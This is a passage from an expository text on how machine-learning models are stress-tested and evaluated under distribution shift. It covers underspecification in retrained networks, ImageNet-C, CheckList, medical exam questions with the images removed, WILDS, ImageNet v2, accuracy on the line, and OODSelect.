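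The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on each skin type. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall. To find out how much of this came from small samples, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the spread again. Chance adequately explained the spread for type II (437 images) but was a less convincing explanation for type IV, a darker type with 798 images (*p* = 0.03). A Bonferroni correction for the four skin types tested would require *p* below 0.0125, and the researchers call the result exploratory. If the difference is real, one copy could pass a fairness audit and another fail it, even though both came from the same training procedure.

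### A hundred language models

The language experiments were larger. At the time, developers commonly built language software by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task, producing 100 models per task.

In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out test. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a stress test for one particular shortcut. In the training data, when two sentences share most of their words, the first usually implies the second, so a model can do well by counting shared words. HANS contains pairs for which this fails. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer",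 though the words are the same.

Scores on HANS and most of the other stress tests varied much more than the held-out scores did. The held-out score also did little to predict which models would do well on the stress tests. Its rank correlation was 0.07 with the HANS score and about 0.4 with the score on misspelled sentences, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A good score on one stress test was usually poor evidence of a good score on another. For example, a model that handled negation well was not much more likely to handle antonyms well.

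Another task was to score how similar two sentences are. The researchers scored "a woman is walking" against "a doctor is walking", did the same with "a man is walking", and took the difference. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model whose scores did not depend on gender would show no correlation. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while agreement with human similarity ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The most accurate models were not reliably the most stereotyped, so accuracy on this task did not require the stereotype.

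Part of the variation came from pretraining. Most developers never repeat that stage, so they inherit whatever the first seed produced. On StereoSet, a separate test of stereotypes, the overall scores of the five pretrained copies of BERT spanned 3.35 points. That was a wider range than among the top six models on the public ranking, which differed in size, design and training data.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the architecture or method behind it. To compare two methods, a researcher would need to train each with several random seeds. That was feasible for BERT in 2020, but very few organisations could afford to pretrain one of today's leading language models five times. The experiments show that the problem was common in networks of that time, but it is not known how widely retrained copies of current models would differ.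 The practical course is therefore to stress test the exact model people will use.

### Corrupted photographs

The same researchers needed stress tests for image classifiers, and they took one from an existing suite. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took its validation pictures and damaged them by computer to make ImageNet-C. There are 15 main types of corruption:

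- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital damage (low contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each comes at five levels of severity, so *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 75 corruptions in its review of the benchmark.

To make most perturbation suites, the builder picks a change that should not affect the right answer, such as adding snow to a photo of a dog, and writes a program that applies it at several strengths to pictures that already have labels. The original labels still apply, so nobody has to relabel the pictures. The builder then publishes the altered pictures so that every later model is tested on the same ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted this partly to stop researchers from choosing whichever corruptions made their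 own method look good.

Their error score compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write *E*<sub>*s*,*c*</sub> for a model's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

CE<sub>*c*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *E*<sub>*s*,*c*</sub>(model) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *E*<sub>*s*,*c*</sub>(AlexNet)

and the overall score is the average of CE<sub>*c*</sub> over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, so that it measures only the damage the corruption does.

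Corruption error and its relative version can give very different impressions. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean pictures and 80% of blurred ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, which looks like progress. But blur adds 36 points of error to both networks, so the relative score is 36/36, or 100%. The newer network is better at recognising objects but no better at coping with blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same in real networks, with relative robustness hardly changing between AlexNet and the ResNets that followed it.

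D'Amour and colleagues ran the suite on 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images. These are the average accuracies at the highest severity, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
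| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

More data and a larger network helped with every corruption shown, but the copies still performed differently from one another. Two copies of BiT would typically differ by a fraction of a point on unaltered pictures and by two points or more on low-contrast pictures.

Critics disagree about whether such suites overestimate or underestimate robustness. Stammel and colleagues argue that they can overestimate it, because developers often apply similar edits to the training pictures, so the model has already learned to handle them. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the opposite criticism, that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications. The suite gives the model no chance to adapt to the damage, whereas a camera with a dirty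 lens produces many pictures with the same smear, which a model could adjust to. The two criticisms can both be right, since a model may benefit from similar edits in training and still adapt further during use.

### Edited sentences

Text is harder to corrupt by formula, because changing one word can reverse the meaning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by adopting the software engineering practice of testing each required behaviour separately. Their method, CheckList, starts with a grid. The rows are abilities that a language model should have, such as handling negation or recognising names, and the columns are three kinds of test. For each cell, the tester asks what could go wrong.

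In an invented example that illustrates the three kinds, an airline uses a model to score customers' messages from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Requirement | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes "I didn't enjoy the food" | The model calls it negative | It scores 0.8 |
| Invariance | Changes "My flight to Chicago was late" to "My flight to Dallas was late" | The answer stays the same | The first is negative, the second neutral |
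| Directional | Adds "The crew were rude" to a complaint | The score does not rise | It rises from 0.20 to 0.35 |

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) compares the minimum functionality test to a unit test in programming. This test needs a correct answer for every sentence. The other two tests are contrastive, so they work on real, unlabelled messages. The directional test can also catch faults that accuracy misses. In the example, the message is classified as negative before and after the addition, but the score moves in the wrong direction.

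Templates make it easy to produce many test sentences. "I didn't {like, enjoy, love} the {food, flight, seat, service}" gives 3 × 4 = 12 sentences, all negative. If the model classifies three of them as positive, its failure rate on the template is 25%. That rate is weak evidence of how often the model misreads real customers, because the 12 sentences are nearly identical.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested CheckList with users as well as on models. A team in charge of a commercial sentiment model had already tested it extensively, but found new, actionable bugs with CheckList. In a second study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. This is good evidence that a grid and templates help people think of failures, though a count of bugs does not measure how much each one would matter to a customer.

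No single suite has replaced these two. Simple corruptions are still in use, and Stammel and colleagues chose five of them in 2026 as the baseline for a newer method. CheckList is less suited to models that write whole paragraphs, because a paragraph has no single label to compare before and after an edit. Some testers now avoid fixed lists. MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes a system by Pan and colleagues that tests medical language models through dynamic red-teaming, in which the tests change to expose weaknesses that a fixed benchmark may miss. Other testers edit the questions in existing exams.

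### Medical questions with the picture removed

In 2025, researchers used the edited-exam approach on leading models that accept both text and images. The multiple-choice questions came from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and each included a case and a picture. The simplest edit was to delete only the picture, which the researchers did for 1,141 *JAMA* questions and 743 from NEJM. They also picked out a smaller group of NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the picture, where guessing would score 20%. The table gives accuracy with the picture and then without it.

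| Model | *JAMA* | NEJM | NEJM, picture essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The scores in the *JAMA* column mainly reflect the exam. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that a reader could answer most *JAMA* questions from the text alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read medical images. The last column is more troubling because four of the models scored well above chance on questions they should not have been able to answer. This suggests that they picked up clues in the wording or the answer options.

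GPT-4o has the lowest score in that column, 3.4%, which is far below chance, because it often declined to answer without the picture. That is arguably the best behaviour of any model in the column, and it is what a doctor would want, but accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The tester has to decide beforehand what a model should do when the picture is missing, and accuracy is the wrong measure if the model should say that it is missing.

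The researchers also changed the prompts by reordering the answer options, which should make no difference. Without pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's did not change. With pictures, most models did slightly better after the reordering. The percentages imply about 175 questions, so GPT-5 got a net ten fewer right. That is weak evidence for any one model, though Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell by four points.

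Changing the wrong options had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced all four with other plausible ones, GPT-5's accuracy without pictures fell to 20.0%, the level of chance with five options, apparently because the clues it had been using were in the original wrong options. With pictures, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, probably because the new options were easier to rule out by looking. In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". A careful reader without the picture might well choose that option, but GPT-5's accuracy without pictures rose to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 45.7%, as it would if the models ruled out "unknown" and guessed among the rest.

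In the last of these tests, the researchers kept the question and the options but swapped the picture for one that supported a different option. A model that reads the picture should change its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned to connect certain pictures with certain answers. A milder explanation is that the unchanged case text may still have pointed towards the original diagnosis, so a model that weighed text and picture together would face conflicting evidence. Testing human doctors on the same altered questions would have helped to show which explanation was right.

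The researchers also read some of the models' explanations. Some explanations supported correct answers with features that were not in the image. In others, an early misreading of the image grew worse as the explanation went on. Anyone who checks a model by reading its explanations would also need to compare them with the image.

All these models are out of date. OpenAI and Google have both released newer generations, and the percentages cannot be carried over to them. The 2025 results also show no clear trend from which to guess how newer models would do. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, lost the most when the NEJM pictures were removed, but partly because it refused to answer. When the pictures were changed, it gained five points while the newer models tested lost between 24 and 34, though it had started from only 36.7%. The finding about *JAMA* is less likely to go out of date,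 since it concerns the questions. The method should also remain useful because it is easy to repeat. Deleting a picture takes no medical knowledge, and anyone with access to a new model can run the test in an afternoon.

### Do artificial changes predict real ones?

A perturbation suite tests a model on altered inputs, such as pixelated images. It is useful for predicting failures in real use only if models that do well on it also do well when real conditions change.

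*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), the first large comparison of robustness to artificial and natural shifts, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included noise and simulated weather, and the natural ones included video frames and photographs collected in a different way. Better classifiers tend to do better on everything (the next section deals with this pattern), so a plain correlation between artificial and natural results would have been misleading. The researchers instead measured whether a model did better under a shift than expected from its ordinary accuracy. Models that were unusually robust to artificial shifts often had little or no such advantage on natural ones. Most techniques for improving robustness did not help with natural shifts either. Training on larger and more varied data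 sometimes helped, but most of the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts remained.

The retrained networks also support this conclusion, though less strongly. D'Amour and colleagues tested their copies on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. The scores of the 50 ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures but only 0.2 on ObjectNet. A tester who chose among the copies by their pixelation scores would have relied on differences much larger than those on the real photographs.

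The main evidence on the other side is the correlation of 0.93 between Stammel and colleagues' generated scans and the real effect of a new X-ray scanner. The generator learns to describe each X-ray by its recorded attributes, such as the make of scanner, and a set of hidden numbers for everything else. To make a "what if" image, it keeps the hidden numbers, changes the recorded scanner, and regenerates the image. This should change the look of the image while leaving the patient's anatomy largely the same.

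They tested the change of scanner in both directions. The classifiers' performance fell substantially in one direction and rose in the other. Tests on the generated images correctly predicted the direction of the change in every case. Tests on the simple edits underestimated the fall and failed to predict the rise, unsurprisingly, since degrading an image seldom makes it easier to classify. For classifiers trained on one sex and tested on the other, the correlation was 0.85 for the generated images and about 0.47 for the best simple edits. When scanner and sex changed together, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.44.

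The figure of 0.93 needs care, however, because it comes from 18 classifiers, nine for each direction, and the two groups moved opposite ways. Any method that separates the groups correctly will get a high correlation, even if it cannot tell which classifier within a group will suffer most. The study also reports Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the test puts a pair of classifiers in the right order. Of the 153 pairs, 81 contain one classifier from each group. A method that ordered all of those correctly and the rest at random would have a τ of about 81/153, or 0.53. The generated scans had a τ of 0.49, and the best simple edit 0.13. The scans therefore predicted well whether a change of scanner would help or harm, but there is little sign that they could rank the classifiers within one change. They did better with the combined changes, where τ was 0.83.

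Mammography was a harder test. The researchers trained nine classifiers of breast density on images from one scanner and tried them on three others. Generated images predicted the direction of the change 96% of the time, but the size of their error differed a good deal by scanner. The table gives the average distance between the predicted change in AUC and the real one, in hundredths:

| Target scanner | Generated images | Best simple edit |
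|---|---|---|
| Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The generator was clearly better by this measure only for the Clearview scanner. For the 2000D, where the method most underestimated the harm, the generator was hardly more accurate than a simple edit.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the simple edits. Stammel and colleagues applied each edit at one fixed strength, such as a brightness factor of 1.5, for every model and scanner, though they acknowledge that the right strength is hard to choose and probably varies. The generator had an advantage because its training images included scans from the target scanners. Adjusting the simple edits to match a few real images from the new scanner might narrow the gap.

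The negative result of 2020 and the positive result of 2026 are compatible because the two studies used artificial tests to answer different questions. The 2020 study tested whether models that cope with general damage, such as noise or snow, also cope with changes that nobody had tried to imitate. The 2026 study imitated a particular change by learning from examples of it. Simple edits did poorly in the 2026 study, which is consistent with the 2020 result.

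The generator requires a record of which scanner took each picture but not of which patients are ill, so a hospital could use it before doctors have diagnosed anyone on the new machine. Garg and colleagues' proof about unlabelled data still applies, so without labels the generator's advantage depends on the assumption that a new scanner changes how a picture looks but not the patient's diagnosis. The researchers made their comparison fit this assumption by choosing real X-rays with the same mix of ages and the same share of pneumonia as the originals. A hospital that buys a new scanner may start seeing different patients at the same time, and the generated images would not show that change.

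## Tests on data collected in other places and conditions

When a hospital installs a model trained on data from other hospitals, its scanners, patients and staff usually differ from theirs. A tester can cover all these differences at once, without guessing which ones matter, by scoring the model on real cases from the new hospital. But a drop in the score is hard to explain, as with any test on new data.

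### Splitting by hospital, camera or year

The *WILDS* collection contains ten tests of this type. Koh and colleagues built them from datasets in which each example has a recorded domain, such as the camera that took a photograph. In most of the tests, they put each domain entirely in either the training data or the test data. One dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Its main test set comes only from cameras absent from training. A random split would put photographs from every camera in both sets, so a model could raise its score by learning which animals usually pass each camera.

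Developers also have to choose settings, such as when to stop training, without using the test set. *WILDS* therefore reserves additional domains for this. Its satellite model trains on images from before 2013, developers choose settings using images from 2013 to 2015, and the test images date from 2016 or later.

These are the results for ordinary training on five of the ten datasets:

| Task | What is new in the test | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
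|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumour in a tissue image | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Find heads of wheat in a field | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from a satellite image | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete a line of code | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

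Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, so errors on rare animals count as much as errors on common ones.

The in-distribution column is hard to produce because test images from different places can differ in difficulty. The wheat model is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields were harder, even a model trained there would score poorly, and comparing scores between the two continents would mistake that difficulty for an effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues avoided this by training a second model on a mixture that included images from the test countries and scoring both models on test-country images. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the 13.7-point gap comes from the training data.

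They did the same for the satellite images. For the animal photographs they relied on the number of cameras, since randomly dividing several hundred cameras should give two groups of about equal difficulty. The tumour data come from only five hospitals, and the 93.2% is for new images from the training hospitals, so harder slides at the fifth hospital could explain some of the 23-point drop. Testing on thousands of images from one new hospital also gives a precise score for that hospital but only weak evidence about other hospitals.

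Koh and colleagues chose datasets for *WILDS* in which performance dropped, so it cannot show how often a change of place or time lowers performance. They examined and left out others in which performance did not drop appreciably, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations and the classification of Yelp reviews by new users. They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts in the data. None was clearly better than ordinary training except on a dataset of toxic comments, where the best method raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56% to 70%.

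### A second ImageNet test set

A model's score can drop sharply even on new data carefully collected to match the original. By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for most of a decade, and many suspected that such heavy reuse had inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a second test set in the same way as the first.

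The researchers took candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original ImageNet pictures, and kept to uploads from a similar period. They then hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, as the creators of ImageNet had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one category and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it was its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could calculate a selection frequency for the old test set. They sampled ten new pictures per category to match that frequency, 10,000 in all, and removed any with wrong labels.

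Every model scored lower on the new pictures, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Their ranking barely changed, however. The top model dropped to third, the fourth-ranked model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

- the difference between a model's score on the old pictures and its true accuracy on the old source, which repeated use of the test set could inflate
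- the difference between its true accuracy on the old source and on the new one
- the difference between its true accuracy on the new source and its score on the new pictures, which is sampling error

Sampling error could explain about one point. If repeated use were the main cause, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their developers had had more chances to fit the old pictures. In fact they lost slightly less. The best model was 26.4 points ahead of AlexNet on the old test and 28.2 points ahead on the new one. Over all the models, the relation was roughly

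new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

and on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the slope was 1.69. This is good evidence that a decade of progress on ImageNet was real. It does not rule out a form of overfitting that cost every model the same number of points.

The remaining explanation is a difference between the sources, and a further experiment showed that even a small difference can affect accuracy. The researchers made two more test sets from the same candidates. One used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other used the ten most frequently selected pictures in each category, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The three new sets all contained correctly labelled pictures from the same website, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points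 between them, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues suggested a simple way in which scores could fall while the ranking survived. Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ and every model a skill *s*, and the model is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

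Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit transform, which is the inverse of Φ, turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, accuracy on one test set is a straight-line function of accuracy on any other. If all pictures in a set are equally difficult and the new set is harder by 0.5, a model that scored 84% falls to 69%, while a model that scored 97.7% falls only to 93%. The better model loses fewer points, as happened with ImageNet. The researchers offered this account as an illustration, not as the true explanation. This account assumes that a more skilful model is more likely to be right about every picture.

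Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained models on data from one source, scored each on held-out data from that source and on data from another, and plotted one score against the other on the probit scale. If the points lie close to a rising line, models that score higher in-distribution also score higher out-of-distribution, a relationship called accuracy on the line. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks.

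The fit was often very close. Its *R*², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet pictures and 0.984 for 162 models on the *WILDS* satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The fit was looser on the *WILDS* animal photographs, where models first trained on ImageNet followed one line (*R*² = 0.88) and models trained from scratch followed another much more loosely (*R*² = 0.54).

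All the models on a line may lose 15 points after a shift, even when the fit is close, but a close fit was still reassuring. If models keep the same ranking after a shift, a developer can choose one using in-distribution scores alone. The fit also seemed to suggest that harmful shortcuts were rare in practice, because a model that gained in-distribution accuracy from a shortcut should do worse than other models once the shortcut stopped working.

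### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues found exceptions. The clearest was the *WILDS* tumour data, where models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced this spread but did not remove it. The spread resembles the underspecification in the retrained networks, and is milder than a reversal, in which models that score higher in one place score lower in the other.

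An invented example shows how a reversal could arise. Suppose a model can recognise an animal by its shape or by the background. Shape gives the right answer 85% of the time everywhere, while background gives it 95% of the time at the old cameras and 60% at the new ones. A model that uses the background for a share *b* of its photographs has an accuracy of 85 + 10*b* at the old cameras and 85 − 25*b* at the new ones. A model with *b* = 0.2 scores 87% at the old cameras and 80% at the new ones, and a model with *b* = 0.6 scores 91% and 70%. Choosing the model with the higher in-distribution score would therefore favour the one that relies more on the background.

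Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in the tumour data. They started with ten copies of a network that the *WILDS* researchers had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly every copy, more training raised accuracy slightly at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one. To get more varied models, they also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these models, accuracy at the old and new hospitals often rose together up to a point, after which one continued to rise while the other fell.

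Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models they compared. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the reversal disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. A study that keeps only the models with the best in-distribution score has the same problem, because it discards those that could have shown a trade-off.

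They found reversals of varying strength in four of five further datasets, using standard training methods. These results show that a tester cannot assume a positive relation, but not how common reversals are. In the tumour data, the ordinary models had very similar in-distribution accuracy, so the trend was clear only with the specially trained ones.

A reversal can have causes other than a shortcut. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that errors in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy in the new setting. A reversal therefore shows that in-distribution accuracy is a bad guide to the new setting, but it does not establish the cause.

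### OODSelect

Teney and colleagues found reversals by changing the set of models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, changed the set of test examples instead. They suspected that a positive relation across a whole test set could hide a negative one in a large part of it, and they wrote a program, OODSelect, to search for such parts.

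The search starts with between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, all trained on the same source. The researchers record each model's in-distribution accuracy and run the model on every out-of-distribution example. The results form a matrix *Z* with a row for each model and a column for each example. The entry *Z*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if model *i* is right about example *j* and 0 if wrong.

An invented case with three models and ten new photographs shows what the program looks for:

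| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Right on photos 1–6 | Right on photos 7–10 | Right on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 | 4 | 60% |
| B | 80% | 4 | 3 | 70% |
| C | 90% | 6 | 2 | 80% |

The models rank in the same order when tested on all ten photographs. The order reverses on the last four, where A gets all four right and C gets two.

A selection vector **s** specifies a subset, with *s*<sub>*j*</sub> = 1 if example *j* is in it and 0 if not. In the invented case, the vector for the last four photographs is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Model *i*'s accuracy on the subset is then

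*a*<sub>*i*</sub>(**s**) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *Z*<sub>*ij*</sub>*s*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub>

For a chosen subset size *S*, the program looks for the vector that makes the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and *a*(**s**) as low as possible, with both on the probit scale. A set of 70,000 X-rays has far too many subsets to try them all. The program therefore lets each *s*<sub>*j*</sub> take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts them all gradually to reduce

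corr(in-distribution accuracy, *a*(**s**)) + λ(*S* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)²

The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size, and λ controls how strong the penalty is. The researchers repeated the search for many sizes and reported the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

A program that searches for a negative correlation will often find one by chance, so the researchers split the models at random. They ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose between versions of the search, and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%.

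The table gives the largest subset for each test set. A few extreme models cannot dominate the rank correlation in the last column.

| Test set | Share in the subset | Correlation, whole set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
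| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals at a new camera | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth, gathered by one institution. The subset contains 55,000 of the fifth collection's 71,433 images, a share that Salaudeen and colleagues round to 75%. PACS is at the other extreme, with only 250 of 3,929 test images in its subset. Its models learn seven kinds of object from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and are tested on sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that a subset this small may not be informative.

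They also report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This holds for the X-rays, but for the sketches and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive at the sizes in the table. The reversal in those two cases seems to depend on a few unusual models.

### Whether the subsets mean what they seem to

The 77% is easily misread, because almost any two models that make different mistakes would give a result like this, even if neither relied on a shortcut. Suppose one model is right about 60% of images and another about 80%, with only the better model right on 25% of the images and only the worse one right on 5%. On the images left after removing that 25%, the worse model scores 80% and the better one 73%.

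Finding images that reverse the models' order is much harder with hundreds of models, because the same images have to work for all of them. The held-out models are therefore the most important control. The correlation stayed negative in them, which would not have happened if the search had only exploited chance errors in the models it used. The result also contradicts the assumption that a better model is more likely to be right about any given image.

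But many of the held-out models have the same design as models in the search, with different settings, so they may share odd mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each family of networks in either the search or the final test, but not both. For the X-rays, the correlation weakened but the conclusion held.

Random subsets nearly always kept a positive correlation, so the reversal is not a result of using fewer images. For the X-rays, the correlation was about as strong as in the whole set once the subset had a few thousand images. To check whether OODSelect had merely found the hardest or mislabeled images, the researchers also measured the correlation on the images that the most models got wrong, and they describe it as close to zero.

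This last control is less convincing for the X-rays. For the hardest 1,000 images or fewer, the correlation is exactly zero, probably because no model got any of them right, so all the models have the same accuracy. For the hardest 2,500 to 10,000, it is between −0.30 and −0.44. OODSelect's subsets of those sizes have correlations below −0.9, so difficulty cannot explain the whole effect, although the hardest images show part of it.

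Differences in labelling could produce the same pattern, because the X-ray collections had different labelling guidelines. If the new institution labels a faint shadow normal and the training hospitals label it abnormal, the model that has best learned the training hospitals' standard will be marked wrong most often. This is concept shift rather than a shortcut, and a doctor might still prefer that model.

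The subset was tested on held-out models but not on held-out images. To learn which patients are at risk, a tester would have to describe the selected X-rays and then check the description on new ones. Salaudeen and colleagues compared the subset with the full set and found that one group of conditions affecting the pleura, the lining of the lungs, was somewhat more common in the subset (68% against 61%). Images labelled as having no abnormality were about equally common in both, so the subset is not just a collection of sick or healthy people. They conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. The seven-point difference is weak support for that, and comparing the models' accuracy on all such patients would be a more direct test. Running OODSelect on held-out images from the training hospitals would also help. If it found equally large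 subsets there, the change of hospital could not be the cause.

A negative correlation also does not show how much worse the better models do on the subset. If accuracy on the subset fell steadily from 76% to 75% as in-distribution accuracy rose, the correlation would be strongly negative but the harm slight. Some public accounts overstate these results. In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations show a tendency across many models, averaged over a subset, so they do not show that the top model comes last or that it is worse for each patient. In an early version of the study's abstract, the positive relation was "often" an artifact of combining different examples.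 In the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

The researchers also tested models that match images with text and had not been trained on these tasks. Their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their accuracy on the original data, with correlations of at least 0.62 on the five image datasets tested. This suggests that the reversals come from what the other models learned from their particular training sources, whether that was a shortcut or a labelling standard. A hospital therefore could not assume that a model with a different training history would fail on the same patients in the published X-ray subset. The result does not prove that models matching images with text avoid shortcuts, because both sets of images were new to them, or possibly both familiar if their training data included the public datasets.

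OODSelect needs hundreds of trained models, so it is mainly useful to people who build or study test sets. A developer with a single finished model needs the slice-finding methods described later.

### From one new setting to another

Most studies of language models use only one out-of-distribution test set per task, and researchers often treat a good score on it as a sign that the model has learned the task properly. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests that assumption by comparing scores on several such sets. A plain correlation between scores on two sets would be misleading, because models that do better in-distribution tend to do better on both. The study therefore uses partial correlations, which it computes by predicting each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score, subtracting the prediction from the actual score, and correlating the remainders.

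Results from different versions of a model could be strongly correlated for one pair of test sets and negatively correlated for another, so a version that did unexpectedly well in one new setting might do unexpectedly badly in a second. A hospital choosing between two models with the same in-distribution score therefore has only a weak reason to prefer the one that did better at one other hospital, unless that hospital differs from the training data in much the same way as its own.

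## Audits of named groups

A subgroup audit is a stratified test that compares how well a model works for groups of people the auditor names in advance, such as women and men. The arithmetic is simple. Most of the work comes earlier, when the auditor chooses the groups, finds out who belongs to each, sets the threshold at which a model's score counts as a yes, and decides which errors to compare.

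### Designing an audit

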